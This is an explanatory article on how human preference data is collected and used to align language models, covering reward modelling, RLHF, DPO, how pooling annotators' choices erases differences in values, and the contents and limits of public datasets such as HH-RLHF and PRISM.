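# Preference data from people with different values: why public datasets are scarce, and how synthetic ones are made and used

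## How preference data is collected and used to align language models

A large language model is first trained to predict the next piece of text in a very large body of writing. It can then continue almost any passage, but it has no particular tendency to answer questions helpfully or refuse dangerous requests. Developers instil those tendencies in a later stage called alignment. Much of this stage uses preference data, which are records of people comparing two answers to the same request and choosing the better one.

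The method assumes that one of the two answers is better. That is harmless when the request is to fix a spreadsheet formula, but on a question about grief, abortion, or what grown children owe their parents, two thoughtful people can choose opposite answers for reasons they would each defend. Standard training has no way to represent this disagreement, and the public datasets researchers would need to improve on it are scarce.

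Preference data consists of preference pairs, each made up of a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as rejected. A person called an annotator chooses among the candidate responses. These usually come from a language model, often the one the developers want to improve, which answers the same prompt more than once. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization* that such comparisons are often easier to collect than expert-written answers.

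### Who the annotators are

*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), OpenAI's paper on InstructGPT, is the best-known account of the procedure. InstructGPT was an early model trained this way. OpenAI hired about 40 freelance contractors through Upwork and Scale AI. Each annotator saw a prompt with four to nine candidate responses and ranked them. One ranking gave many preference pairs, from six for four responses to thirty-six for nine. The prompts came mostly from OpenAI's customers, more than 96% of the data was in English, and the annotators were mainly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia.

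OpenAI chose the InstructGPT annotators partly for how often they agreed with its researchers on a trial task. The researchers also wrote the instructions and settled doubtful cases in a shared chat room. Two annotators still agreed on a comparison only about 73% of the time. A second group, whom OpenAI had not screened, agreed slightly more often, at 77%, so the screening cannot have done much to produce consensus. Some of the disagreement must be due to carelessness or unclear prompts, and some may be due to different values. The InstructGPT data can seldom help distinguish these causes, because OpenAI saved money by having only one contractor label each comparison in most cases.

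Ziems, Zhao and colleagues (2026) observe in *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* that annotators often have little say over the values in their labels. Project managers and paying clients tend to decide those values.

### From choices to a score

Developers next turn the pairs into a reward model, a model trained on preference pairs to score how much a response would be preferred. In practice they take a language model, remove its last layer and put in one that outputs a single number. The link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which dates from 1952:

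P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

Here A and B are two responses to the same prompt, r(A) and r(B) are their reward model scores, and P is the probability that an annotator picks A. The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−z)), turns any number z into a probability between 0 and 1. If the scores are equal, the formula predicts that annotators pick each response half the time. If A scores 1 point higher, it predicts that they pick A about 73% of the time, and if A scores 3 points higher, about 95%. The gap between the scores equals the logarithm of the odds that an annotator picks A: r(A) − r(B) = ln(P/(1 − P)).

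Training adjusts the model's scores to make the recorded choices probable. For each pair, the loss is −ln sigmoid(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), where r is the score. The loss is about 0.31 if the model gave the annotator's choice a probability of 73%, and about 1.31 if it gave that choice 27%. Training lowers the average loss over all pairs. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes this as logistic regression on reward differences. Because only differences enter the loss, adding ten to every score for a prompt would not change any prediction, so a score has no meaning on its own.

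*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the formula's assumptions: preferences are transitive, a single number can capture them, only the difference between two numbers matters, and choices are independent across pairs and unaffected by who the annotator is. The last assumption causes most of the trouble when values conflict, because the function r takes a prompt and a response as inputs but no information about the annotator.

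There are two common ways to use the pairs from here. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm shifts the language model towards responses with higher scores. Developers subtract a penalty for drifting too far from the model they started with, the reference model:

average reward − β × KL(new model, reference model)

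KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the new model's probabilities over responses differ from the old model's, and β sets how strongly training penalizes that difference.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Rafailov and colleagues started from the known result that the model that maximises the expression above gives each response a probability proportional to its reference probability times e^(r/β). Solving for r gives β times the logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the reference probability, plus a constant that cancels within a pair. Substituting this for r in the Bradley-Terry loss allows the language model to be trained on that loss directly. Each training step raises the probability of the preferred response and lowers that of the rejected one, with a stronger effect where the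 model has the order wrong. DPO is simpler than RLHF and takes less computation, but it uses the same pairs and makes the same assumption about annotators.

### What happens when people want opposite things

Suppose users who have lost a parent ask a chatbot for help, and annotators choose between a secular reply about friends, rest and the slow course of grief, and a religious reply about prayer and an afterlife. Sixty per cent of users always prefer the secular reply, and forty per cent always prefer the religious one.

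When the choices are pooled, the secular reply is preferred in 60 of every 100 pairs. The reward model's loss is lowest when it predicts this preference with probability 0.6, which corresponds to a reward gap of ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, between the two replies. That gap doesn't match any individual user's preferences. Training on one secular user's choices would widen the gap without limit, because that user always picks the secular reply, and training on one religious user's choices would do the same in the other direction. A gap of 0.41 would be right if every user picked the secular reply 60% of the time, and nobody could tell from the pooled pairs alone whether that was the case.

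A language model that maximises the reward will always give the secular reply, even if that reply's reward is only slightly higher. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a 51 to 49 split, in which the model also never gives the reply the minority prefers.

The penalty for drift changes this, though not in any principled way. From the result that DPO uses, the trained model's odds of giving the secular reply are the reference model's odds times 1.5^(1/β). Some cases:

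| Reference model's share of secular replies | β | Trained model's share of secular replies |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 60% |
| 50% | 0.1 | 98% |
| 90% | 1 | 93% |
| 10% | 1 | 14% |

Only the first row reproduces the population's preferences. In the last row, the majority's preferred reply has become rare because the reference model gave it a low probability. When Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from two real models, Llama-2-7B and OPT-1.3B, the reference model very often put nearly all of its probability on one of the two, so the even split in the first row is unrealistic. They suspect that response length is the cause, since longer texts are almost always less probable. DPO has the same dependence on the reference model, and *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) adds that DPO's implied reward is undefined for any response the reference model would never produce.

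Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a term that favours spreading probability over many responses, chosen so that the best model reproduces the reward model's proportions exactly. In their experiments, a measure of mismatch fell by 29% for one model and 41% for the other. But if the model has no information about who is asking, a perfect match would serve the mourners slightly worse than always giving the secular reply. Always giving that reply pleases 60% of them, while giving it at random 60% of the time pleases 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4, or 52%.

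Training on pooled preferences does not necessarily produce a reward model that follows the majority. In *Distributional Preference Learning*, Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) use the term hidden context for anything that affects an annotator's choice but is not an input to the reward model. Their main example is the annotator's identity. They prove that if annotators compare randomly chosen pairs, Bradley-Terry training ranks responses by Borda count, a voting rule that scores each option by its average share of wins against the others.

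Adding a third reply that quotes scripture at length and offers little else changes the result. Secular users rank it last, and religious users rank it between the warmer religious reply and the secular one. The secular reply still wins 60% of its comparisons with each of the others. The warmer religious reply wins 40% of its comparisons with the secular reply and 100% with the scripture reply, an average of 70%, so the reward model now ranks it first, even though 60% of users prefer the secular reply. The result therefore depends on which candidate responses the developers happened to include.

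Borda count also ignores how much a choice matters to each person. Siththaranjan and colleagues imagine a college-admissions chatbot whose users are mostly well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, an American aid scheme for poorer students. Training on all users' choices would spare most of them a small annoyance, but the few poorer students would no longer learn how they could afford college.

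### Aggregated and disaggregated datasets

Most dataset builders discard the record of who chose what before anyone trains a model. *On Releasing Annotator-Level Labels and Information in Datasets* (Prabhakaran, Mostafazadeh Davani and Díaz, 2021) distinguishes four levels of release. At the first, the builders publish one label per item, usually the majority's. At the second, they publish how the labels were split. At the third, they publish each person's labels under an anonymous identifier, and at the fourth they add information about each person, such as age, politics or answers to a survey about values. Datasets at the first two levels are called aggregated, and those at the last two, which keep each person's choices separate, are called disaggregated.

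The first level discards more than the pooling in the example. If the builders take a majority vote on each prompt before training, the forty per cent disappear from the data, and the reward gap grows beyond 0.41 for as long as training runs. *When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes this step, voting or merging rankings, as the norm in current work. The second level shows the 60 to 40 split, but not whether the people who chose the religious reply on this prompt also chose one on the next. The third level shows that, and the fourth could show whether those people share a country or a faith.

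Prabhakaran and colleagues measured how well a majority vote represents individual annotators, using labels for short texts rather than preference pairs. They scored each annotator's agreement with the majority on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Scores fell below 0.3 for 27 of 82 annotators judging whether a text expressed disgust, and for more than 450 of 1,481 judging whether a text was positive. Some of those people were surely careless. White annotators agreed with the majority somewhat more than Black annotators did (0.42 against 0.37). This gap was statistically significant but small compared with the variation within each group, and the differences by gender and by political affiliation were not significant. On this evidence, a person's demographic group is a weak substitute for a record of that person's own choices.

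With a disaggregated dataset, researchers can train a separate reward model on each person's pairs, or train one shared model that takes the annotator's identifier as an extra input, so that r depends on the person. Either method can score the same response differently for the two groups of mourners.

### Pluralistic alignment

Pluralistic alignment means aligning models to serve people with different values rather than one average person. *A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore et al., 2024) divides this goal into three, each of which needs different data.

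An Overton-pluralistic model presents the whole range of reasonable answers. (Political scientists use "Overton window" for the range of opinions that a public finds acceptable.) Asked about the loss, it would offer both kinds of comfort in one reply. To train or test such a model, researchers need to know which answers belong in the range. Sorensen and colleagues suggest surveying a population, grouping its answers, then polling again on which groups are reasonable and keeping those with some minimum level of support. This requires counting supporters but not knowing who they are. Preference pairs can help if the candidates include a reply that covers the range, but a model can't learn to combine views from a choice between two one-sided replies. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) reports that RLHF can train a single small model to answer in this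 way, whereas an earlier system needed several community-specific models and another to summarise their answers.

Under steerable pluralism, a model should answer faithfully from whatever perspective someone specifies, such as Catholicism or a particular ethical theory. Either people who hold that perspective judge the responses, or researchers train a reward model for each perspective. Both methods require each choice to be labelled with the perspective it represents. Faithfulness is hard to verify from the answers alone. *Whose Alignment?* (2026), a study of models making decisions under organisations' policies, found that in one domain, models reached similar accuracy despite following the prescribed process to very different degrees.

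Under distributional pluralism, a model gives each answer as often as a particular population does. This requires data on how often a named population gives each answer. Opinion surveys supply it for multiple-choice questions, but almost nothing supplies it for open-ended ones. Sorensen and colleagues compared several models with survey answers before and after alignment, using a distance that is 0 when two distributions match. For American respondents, the distance rose from 0.37 to 0.53 for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 and from 0.36 to 0.52 for Gemma 7B, and it rose for nearly every other model they tried. These models are old, and the comparison doesn't separate the effect of preference training from that of other fine-tuning, but the increase is what we would expect from the 60/40 example.

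The same paper proposes a more demanding benchmark, which estimates a separate preference function for each member of a "jury" of annotators and combines these functions by an explicit rule, such as taking the average or the welfare of the worst-off member. The researchers say its main limitation is the amount of data it may take to estimate each juror's preferences.

A method for handling conflicting preferences needs many choices from each person, linked to that person, on prompts where people want different things. The usual way of collecting data yields few such records. Researchers who lack them often turn to synthetic preference data, in which a rule, formula or model, instead of a person, assigns the choice in each pair. Others create a conflict by combining data. Siththaranjan and colleagues combined pairs from annotators told to pick the more helpful response with pairs from annotators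 told to pick the less harmful one, so that a difference in instructions stood in for a difference between people. Dong and colleagues compared eight methods for learning individual preferences on three datasets, of which two were synthetic and the third held five people's choices between summaries of Reddit posts.

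## When disagreement between annotators reflects different values

Value divergence is stable disagreement that comes from what people consider important, not from error, ambiguity or taste in style. Two annotators show value divergence on a preference pair if they choose opposite responses, if each would usually make the same choice again, if they understand the prompt and task the same way and know the same relevant facts, and if they would still disagree after both responses were edited to have the same length, layout and tone.

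A recorded choice shows which option an annotator picked but not why, so a misclick leaves the same entry in a dataset as a choice based on a lifelong conviction.

### Disagreements that look alike

Suppose an 82-year-old woman has had a fall and wants to go on living alone. Her daughter asks a chatbot whether to press her to move into a care home. Response A explains how to make the mother's flat safer, and Response B argues for the move. One annotator chooses A and another chooses B. They could disagree for any of the following reasons.

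| Cause | What happened | What would end the disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | One annotator was tired and mixed up the responses | Asking again the next day |
| Ambiguous prompt | One assumed that the mother has dementia, which the prompt does not mention | A fuller prompt |
| Different reading of the task | One chose the reply she would want, the other the reply he thought the company would want | Clearer instructions |
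| Taste | One likes short replies, and B is shorter | Rewriting both at the same length |
| Knowledge | One is a nurse and knows how often a second fall follows a first | Giving both the same facts |
| Values | One thinks a competent adult's wishes settle the matter, the other that a family must keep her safe | None of these |

Asking annotators the same question again exposes carelessness, but most other causes of disagreement are stable, as differences in values are. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) splits the error in a label into the difficulty of the item, the annotator's stable tendencies, and situational noise such as fatigue. In one of its illustrations, two annotators judge twice whether vitamin D deficiency can raise the risk of fractures. One answers "true" both times and the other "false" both times, because only one has the medical knowledge.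 Someone who looked only at consistency might mistake this for a difference in values.

That version of the model gives each item one correct label. For value-laden tasks, Chew and colleagues let the correct label differ between annotators, so a label is an error when it departs from the annotator's own view. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (2021) defines label noise similarly, as a mismatch between the label a rater reports and their true internal judgement. Under this definition, disagreeing with the majority doesn't make a label wrong, so researchers have to ask the dissenting annotator again to find out whether it was an error.

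*VariErr NLI* (2024) describes such an exercise for the task of deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Four annotators labelled 500 items and explained their labels, then judged whether their own and each other's explanations were valid. An average of 1.50 different labels per item passed the annotators' checks of their own work, and 1.28 passed the checks by peers, where 1 would mean full agreement. So people can disagree sincerely on a task in which values hardly matter. The gap between the two figures is harder to interpret, because a peer may reject a label as a mistake or because they read the sentences differently.

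### Hard cases

Two annotators can share the same values and still disagree, either because they estimate a risk differently or because they weigh those values differently. Suppose both care about the mother's safety and her independence, but one thinks her chance of another serious fall this year is 5% and the other thinks it is 40%. If they agreed after a doctor gave them the same figure, they differed in knowledge. But if both accept a figure of 20%, and only one thinks that risk is acceptable for a year at home, they give safety and independence different weights. This is value divergence, since the weights decide the choice. Many family and political disputes probably have this form, because few people think that safety or freedom counts for nothing.

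Religious disagreements are harder to classify. The mourners who want a reply about prayer disagree with the others partly about whether the dead live on, which is a matter of fact, and the definition excludes disagreements that come from different knowledge. But that exclusion only makes sense for facts that someone could supply and both annotators would accept. No such fact is available about the afterlife, so the mourners' disagreement counts as a difference in values.

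Style can also reflect values. Finding a blunt reply tiresome is a matter of taste, but thinking it wrong to write bluntly to a bereaved person is a value judgment. Rewriting both replies in the same tone would remove the bluntness that annotators disagree about, so the condition about style misses some real value divergence.

The stability condition also misses some cases. An annotator who feels the pull of both duties may choose A on Monday and B on Thursday. Her own values conflict, but her choices look like careless ones. Dong and colleagues cite research in which people answered less consistently when they lacked strong attitudes on a subject, so unstable choices may also mean that the annotator has no strong view.

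### Why one choice per person is not enough

If A wins 60% of all choices against B, 60% of people may always choose A, or everyone may waver and choose A 60% of the time. In both cases, two random people agree 52% of the time (0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4), so having more people judge the pair once each can't distinguish the two populations. They differ only in how often people repeat their own choice when asked again.

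| Population | Choices for A | Two random people agree | One person agrees with herself |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% always choose A, 40% always choose B | 60% | 52% | 100% |
| 60% choose A 90% of the time, 40% choose A 15% of the time | 60% | 52% | 79% |
| Everyone chooses A 60% of the time | 60% | 52% | 52% |

There is a general rule behind the table. If p is a person's probability of choosing A, then

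self-agreement − agreement between two people = 2 × Var(p)

where Var(p) is the variance of p across the population. It is 0.24 in the top row, 0.135 in the middle row and zero in the bottom row, where nobody stably disagrees with anybody.

In *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025) assume that people fall into types, each with its own reward function. They prove that when preference data lacks information about annotators, no algorithm can always recover the ranking of responses by average reward across types. The estimators behind most practical learning methods also cannot recover how much the types differ.

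Data that link two choices to each person are enough to estimate that difference. Let J₁ be the chance that a person chooses A twice, and J₂ the chance that she chooses A and then B. Then J₁ + J₂ is the overall chance of choosing A, and J₁ − (J₁ + J₂)² equals Var(p). This gives 0.6 − 0.36 = 0.24 in the top row and 0.36 − 0.36 = 0 in the bottom row. Shirali and colleagues train a model on linked choices about different prompts, then use it to predict two choices on the same pair, so nobody has to answer the same question twice. The estimate therefore depends on how well the model generalises.

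People asked the same question twice may remember their first answer and repeat it to seem consistent. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a test that guards against this by having ten participants judge the same pairs of chatbot responses again after three days, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same response in 51 of 75 comparisons, or 68%. The rate was 74% where they had first called one response much better and 59% where they had called it slightly better. The second group had only 29 comparisons, so random choices could easily give 59%. The sample is tiny, and the responses differed in whether the chatbot used stored personal details, so the 68% can't be generalized to questions about values.

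As a rough illustration, suppose a person has a usual choice on each pair and follows it 80% of the time. If she judges the same pair twice, her answers will match 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). Two such people with the same usual choices would therefore disagree on 32% of pairs, even with no difference in values.

### Measuring disagreement

Dong and colleagues describe preference datasets with several measures, which a small invented example makes concrete. Five annotators judge the same eight preference pairs.

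| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Majority-vote accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | A | 8 of 8 (100%) |
| Ben | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | B | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Carla | A | B | A | B | B | B | A | A | 7 of 8 (88%) |
| Dev | A | B | B | B | A | A | A | A | 6 of 8 (75%) |
| Esi | A | B | A | A | B | A | B | B | 3 of 8 (38%) |
| Majority | A | B | A | B | A | B | A | A | |
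| Share departing from it | 0% | 0% | 20% | 20% | 40% | 40% | 20% | 40% | |

Annotators disagree on six of the eight pairs (75%). On three of the eight (38%), pairs 5, 6 and 8, at least 30% of annotators depart from the majority. Majority-vote accuracy is the share of one person's choices that match the majority's. Dong and colleagues call anyone below 50% a minority user, which here applies only to Esi.

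None of these three numbers proves that the annotators have different values. If all five had the same usual choices and followed them 80% of the time, about 67% of pairs would show some disagreement, and about 26% would reach the 30% threshold. Five people flipping coins would each match the majority 69% of the time, because each person's own vote helps to form it. The 50% line for minority users, which Dong and colleagues equate with random performance, is therefore below chance for a group of five. Esi's rate is well below 69%, though on eight pairs this could still be bad luck.

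Within-person consistency, which is how often a person makes the same choice when asked the same question again, would help settle the matter. If Esi repeats all eight choices, she has stable preferences that the majority does not share, though they may still be about length.

Room for personalisation is the gap between how consistent individuals are and how well one shared model predicts their choices. A model that always predicted the majority's choice would be right about 31 of the 40 choices in the table, or 78%. Dong and colleagues, judging from survey research, think that human consistency probably does not exceed 90%. At that level, the average room here would be about 12 percentage points, and Esi's would be over 50. Self-agreement is only a rough ceiling on a model's accuracy. People who follow their usual choice 80% of the time repeat themselves only 68% of the time, but a model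 that had learned their usual choices would predict about 80% of their choices correctly.

### What annotators disagree about

*Diverging Preferences* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) examines why annotators disagreed in MultiPref and HelpSteer2, two datasets in which several annotators judged each pair of responses. The researchers read a sample of the cases where annotators preferred opposite responses and sorted the causes into ten categories.

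| Cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Underspecified task | 20% | 22% |
| Verbosity | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Model's capabilities | 4% | 4% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| Two kinds of refusal | 20% | 0% |
| Errors in the responses | 14% | 24% |

The columns add up to more than 100% because one disagreement can have several causes. Zhang and colleagues conclude that most disagreement comes from annotators' individual preferences and not from their mistakes. This is a reason not to treat disagreement as noise, but it is weak evidence that annotators hold different values, because the most common preference is about length. The categories for safety and refusals come closest to values. In one example, the prompt is a request for acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet,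 and one response rejects the idea while the other lists some ways.

These findings are limited because the researchers inferred the causes of disagreement from the pairs, without the annotators' reasons, and agreed with one another only moderately (a kappa of about 0.6, where 1 is perfect). Many of the prompts, such as one about whether a gold or a silver necklace makes the better gift, also gave values little chance to matter.

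In *What's In My Human Feedback?*, Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026) studied a dataset that should be more likely to show differences in values, because its builders asked annotators to start conversations about values and had a model write candidate responses with diverse values in mind. Movva and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that breaks the difference between two responses into a few features that people can name. They then estimated how strongly each feature affected each annotator's choices, and how much that effect varied between annotators.

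Annotators disagreed about features related to values, but they disagreed more about layout. Most preferred lists to paragraphs, while an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. The spread between annotators on this feature was 0.42 on the scale of the analysis. The next most divisive feature, also about layout, had a spread of 0.22. Features closer to values followed just behind, including an emphasis on environmental sustainability (0.22) and cultural or spiritual reflection in place of practical detail (0.21). The least divisive features, such as outdoor activities, had a spread of about 0.07. If the effects follow the bell curve that the analysis assumes, roughly one annotator in ten leans towards responses that stress sustainability, and about as many lean towards cultural or spiritual reflection.

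A preference that looks political may not reflect annotators' political values. In the same dataset, a response's predicted chance of winning fell by 34 percentage points when it stressed sustainability. After reading examples, Movva and colleagues attributed this to relevance, because the prompts were not about sustainability. Indifference to the environment also seems an unlikely explanation, since 75% of the annotators place themselves in the centre or on the left.

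### Hidden context and Borda count

All of these causes of disagreement can affect a reward model at once when it is trained on pooled pairs. Siththaranjan and colleagues use "hidden context" to cover noise and different readings of the task as well as different values. Their result that training ranks responses by Borda count follows from the Bradley-Terry loss. At the minimum of this loss, each response's predicted wins, summed over its comparisons with all the others, equal its actual wins. A response with a higher score always has more predicted wins, so ranking by score is the same as ranking by actual wins, which is the Borda ranking.

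Shirali and colleagues give an example with three groups of equal size who choose between summaries. The numbers are each group's rewards.

| | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group that wants long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Group that wants short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Group that mildly prefers medium ones | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average reward | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |
| Average share of wins, if everyone picks the higher reward | 42% | 67% | 42% |

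The medium summary has the lowest average reward and the highest Borda count. If choices are noisy, as Shirali and colleagues assume, it still ranks first, but only by about 50.3% to 49.8%. The example is about taste, but the arithmetic would be the same if the three options were advice to leave the mother at home, to try a month in a care home, and to move her there permanently.

Siththaranjan and colleagues show that a response's Borda count is its percentile in each person's own ranking, averaged over people. The count therefore doesn't reflect how strongly people feel. A reward of 4 counts the same as a reward of 2 if each puts the response at the top of that person's ranking.

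Pooling annotators' judgements sometimes does no harm. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that Borda count ranks responses by average utility if the hidden part of people's judgements varies independently for each response and with the same distribution, under a mild further condition. Random mistakes come fairly close to varying this way, but differences in values generally don't, because people disagree far more about some responses than about others. Whether developers can trust a pooled ranking depends partly on why the annotators disagree, which developers can't learn from the pooled data.

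The ranking depends on how often each response appears, as well as on which responses the developers include. In another of Shirali and colleagues' examples, raising a third response from 2% to 4% of the alternatives reverses the order of the other two. They also estimated how much respondents valued the options in 1,519 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. Showing some options more often than others could change the Borda ranking in 306 of the questions, and the top option in 136.

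Annotators who understand the rule have a reason to misreport their preferences, a known weakness of Borda count as a voting rule. In the mourners example, the warmer religious reply came first with 70% although 60% of users preferred the secular one. If the secular users falsely ranked the scripture reply above the warmer religious reply, the warmer reply would fall to 40% and the secular reply would win with 60%. They could make these false choices consistently, so asking them again would not expose the misreporting.

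As a partial remedy, Siththaranjan and colleagues propose distributional preference learning, which gives each response a range of possible scores instead of a single one. A wide range suggests that something hidden affects the choice. They tested the method on their mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness pairs. The responses themselves explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness data alone, 77% for the harmlessness data alone, and 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected the mixture without labels showing which instruction each annotator had followed. But because it learns from anonymous comparisons, it would give the same result for a population split 60 to 40 by conviction as for one in which everybody wavers in that proportion.

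## What public datasets of real people contain, and why there are so few

To study value divergence, researchers need several linked choices from each person, annotators who plausibly differ in their values, and prompts where those differences would affect their choices. Most public datasets lack at least one of these because their builders wanted a model whose answers people like better on average.

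### Datasets for training a general assistant

Anthropic collected HH-RLHF (HH for "helpful and harmless") for its early assistants. According to *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), annotators chatted with a model about any task or topic, saw two responses at each turn and chose the more helpful and honest one. In separate conversations, they tried to get harmful replies from the model and chose the more harmful of the two. Most of the data came from American workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online tasks. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) counts 169,352 comparisons by 115 annotators in the release. The release does not show which annotator made each choice.

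*MixDPO* (2026), which tests a training method for varied preferences, uses HH-RLHF as a control case with relatively uniform preferences, because the dataset has no demographic labels. But annotators from different groups may still have disagreed, and without labels those differences can't be seen.

OpenAI's Reddit dataset, often called TL;DR, holds 64,832 comparisons between short summaries of Reddit posts. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, asked annotators to judge how faithfully each summary conveyed the post, a judgment that depends little on values. In an optional survey that 21 annotators answered, 45% gave their nationality as American and 30% as Filipino. The five people whose choices between Reddit summaries Dong and colleagues analysed appear to come from this dataset. If so, the dataset lets researchers tell at least some annotators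 apart.

*OpenAssistant Conversations* (Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues, 2023) reports that more than 13,500 volunteers produced 161,443 messages in 35 languages and 461,292 quality ratings. Most of the contributions are in a few languages. Ziems and colleagues put English at 50%, German at 20% and Spanish at 10%, while Zhang, Milli and colleagues describe the dataset as mostly English and Spanish and consider its volunteers unrepresentative.

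Chatbot Arena is a public website that began at the University of California, Berkeley, in 2023. Visitors type a prompt, two anonymous models reply, and the visitor picks the better reply. Its data covers 96 languages, but Ziems and colleagues note that the vast majority is in English. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, write that the site draws on a narrow community whose prompts lean towards coding and other tasks. The votes therefore mostly show which model is better at the tasks visitors want done.

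PKU-SafeRLHF, from Peking University, records separate judgements about which response is more helpful and which is less harmful. These judgements can conflict, but the conflict is between two criteria, not two groups of people. Zhang, Milli and colleagues left safety data of this kind out of their experiments because its topics do not bring out large differences in values.

DICES comes closer because several people judge each conversation and the dataset includes their demographic details. But they judge whether a chatbot's behaviour is safe, not which of two responses they prefer. A researcher could use it to study whether women and men see the same reply as unsafe, but not to train a model on what either group prefers.

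| Dataset | People | Countries | Languages | Comparisons | Median choices per person | People per prompt | Identities kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | 115 | Mostly US | English | 169,352 | Unknown | 1 | No |
| TL;DR | — | US, Philippines, others | English | 64,832 | — | Usually 1 | Apparently |
| OpenAssistant | Over 13,500 | Worldwide | 35 | 461,292 ratings | — | — | — |
| Chatbot Arena | — | — | 96, mostly English | — | — | — | — |
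| DICES | — | — | — | Safety ratings | — | Several | Demographics given |
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 by birth, 38 by residence | 99% English | 27,172 | 19 | 1 | Yes |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | 5, with 66% of comparisons not in English | 233,319 | 67 | 10 or more on 2,582 prompts | Yes |

A dash marks a figure missing from the papers cited here. Each time a person judges a set of responses counts as one comparison. A set has two responses in HH-RLHF and TL;DR, up to four in PRISM and four in Community Alignment.

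### PRISM

Kirk and colleagues designed PRISM to record disagreement about values. In November and December 2023 they recruited 1,500 people through Prolific, a website where people take part in paid studies. Each participant first filled in a survey about their background, described their values in a few sentences, wrote rules for how an AI model should behave, and rated how much they cared about qualities such as factuality, safety and reflecting their own values.

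Kirk and colleagues then asked each participant to have six conversations with chatbots: two about anything, two about something important to them or to their values, and two about something that people in their community would disagree on. Participants wrote their own opening messages, received replies from up to four of 21 models, and rated each reply on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The slider recorded a score from 1 to 100 that participants could not see. The model with the best score then continued the conversation, offering two replies per turn. In total, 1,396 people reached this stage and produced 8,011 conversations with 68,371 scored replies. Each score is linked to the participant's identifier and survey answers. Participants received no guidelines on what made a good reply.

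Unlike a plain choice, the scores show how strongly someone prefers one reply to another, but two people can use the same slider differently. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites research in which preferences inferred from ratings differed significantly from those inferred from rankings. Kirk and colleagues write that, in hindsight, they might have done better to ask for rankings as well. They also suspect that some participants kept talking to a bad model because it was more entertaining.

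#### Who took part

The figure of 75 countries refers to where participants were born, and it makes the sample look more widely spread than it is. (The published table lists 74, plus a row for people who preferred not to say.) The United States and Britain account for 42% of participants by birth and 48% by residence. South Africa, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand, Chile, Canada and Israel have between 47 and 91 participants each. The remaining 65 countries account for 418 participants, and 23 of those countries have only one each. Nine participants were born in India, four in China and one in Brazil.

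Religions are just as unevenly represented. Half of the participants have no religion and about a third are Christian, but there are only 31 Muslims, 12 Buddhists and 5 Hindus. A researcher could use PRISM to compare religious and secular preferences about grief, but most of the religious participants would be Christian. Nearly 59% of all participants have a university degree.

The skew towards the United States and Britain was partly deliberate. Prolific offered samples matched to the census on age, ethnicity and gender only for those two countries, and only with at least 300 people. Kirk and colleagues wanted one or two samples that could represent a whole population, so they accepted the imbalance. When they later adjusted both samples to fit census figures more closely, 243 people remained in the British sample and 230 in the American one. The British sample still had too few people over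 65, and the American sample had too many white people.

#### What participants asked and preferred

Software sorted 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. The topics depended heavily on the instructions. Participants asked to discuss something controversial brought up abortion, gender identity and the Israeli-Palestinian conflict, while those with a free choice asked about recipes, travel and popular culture. After controlling for conversation type, 11% of the tested links between identity and topic were statistically significant, compared with about 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people raised gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, older people talked more about elections and travel, and Americans asked about abortion more often than people from any other region.

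These results concern what people ask, not what they prefer. Better evidence about preferences comes from cases where different people happened to ask the same question. For example, seven religious and seven irreligious participants asked versions of "Does God exist?" Kirk and colleagues report that preferences still differed between people who asked the same question. Fourteen people are too few to tell whether the preferences of religious and irreligious participants differed systematically.

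Kirk and colleagues also ranked the 21 models by how often their replies beat others, and repeated the ranking for subgroups. PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, Llama 7B fell seven among participants from Asia, and Mistral 7B rose seven among those from Africa. These regional shifts may be mostly noise rather than cultural differences. PRISM has only 60 people born in Asia and 118 born in Africa, and in the same analysis, random draws of 100 participants reshuffled the top ten models almost freely.

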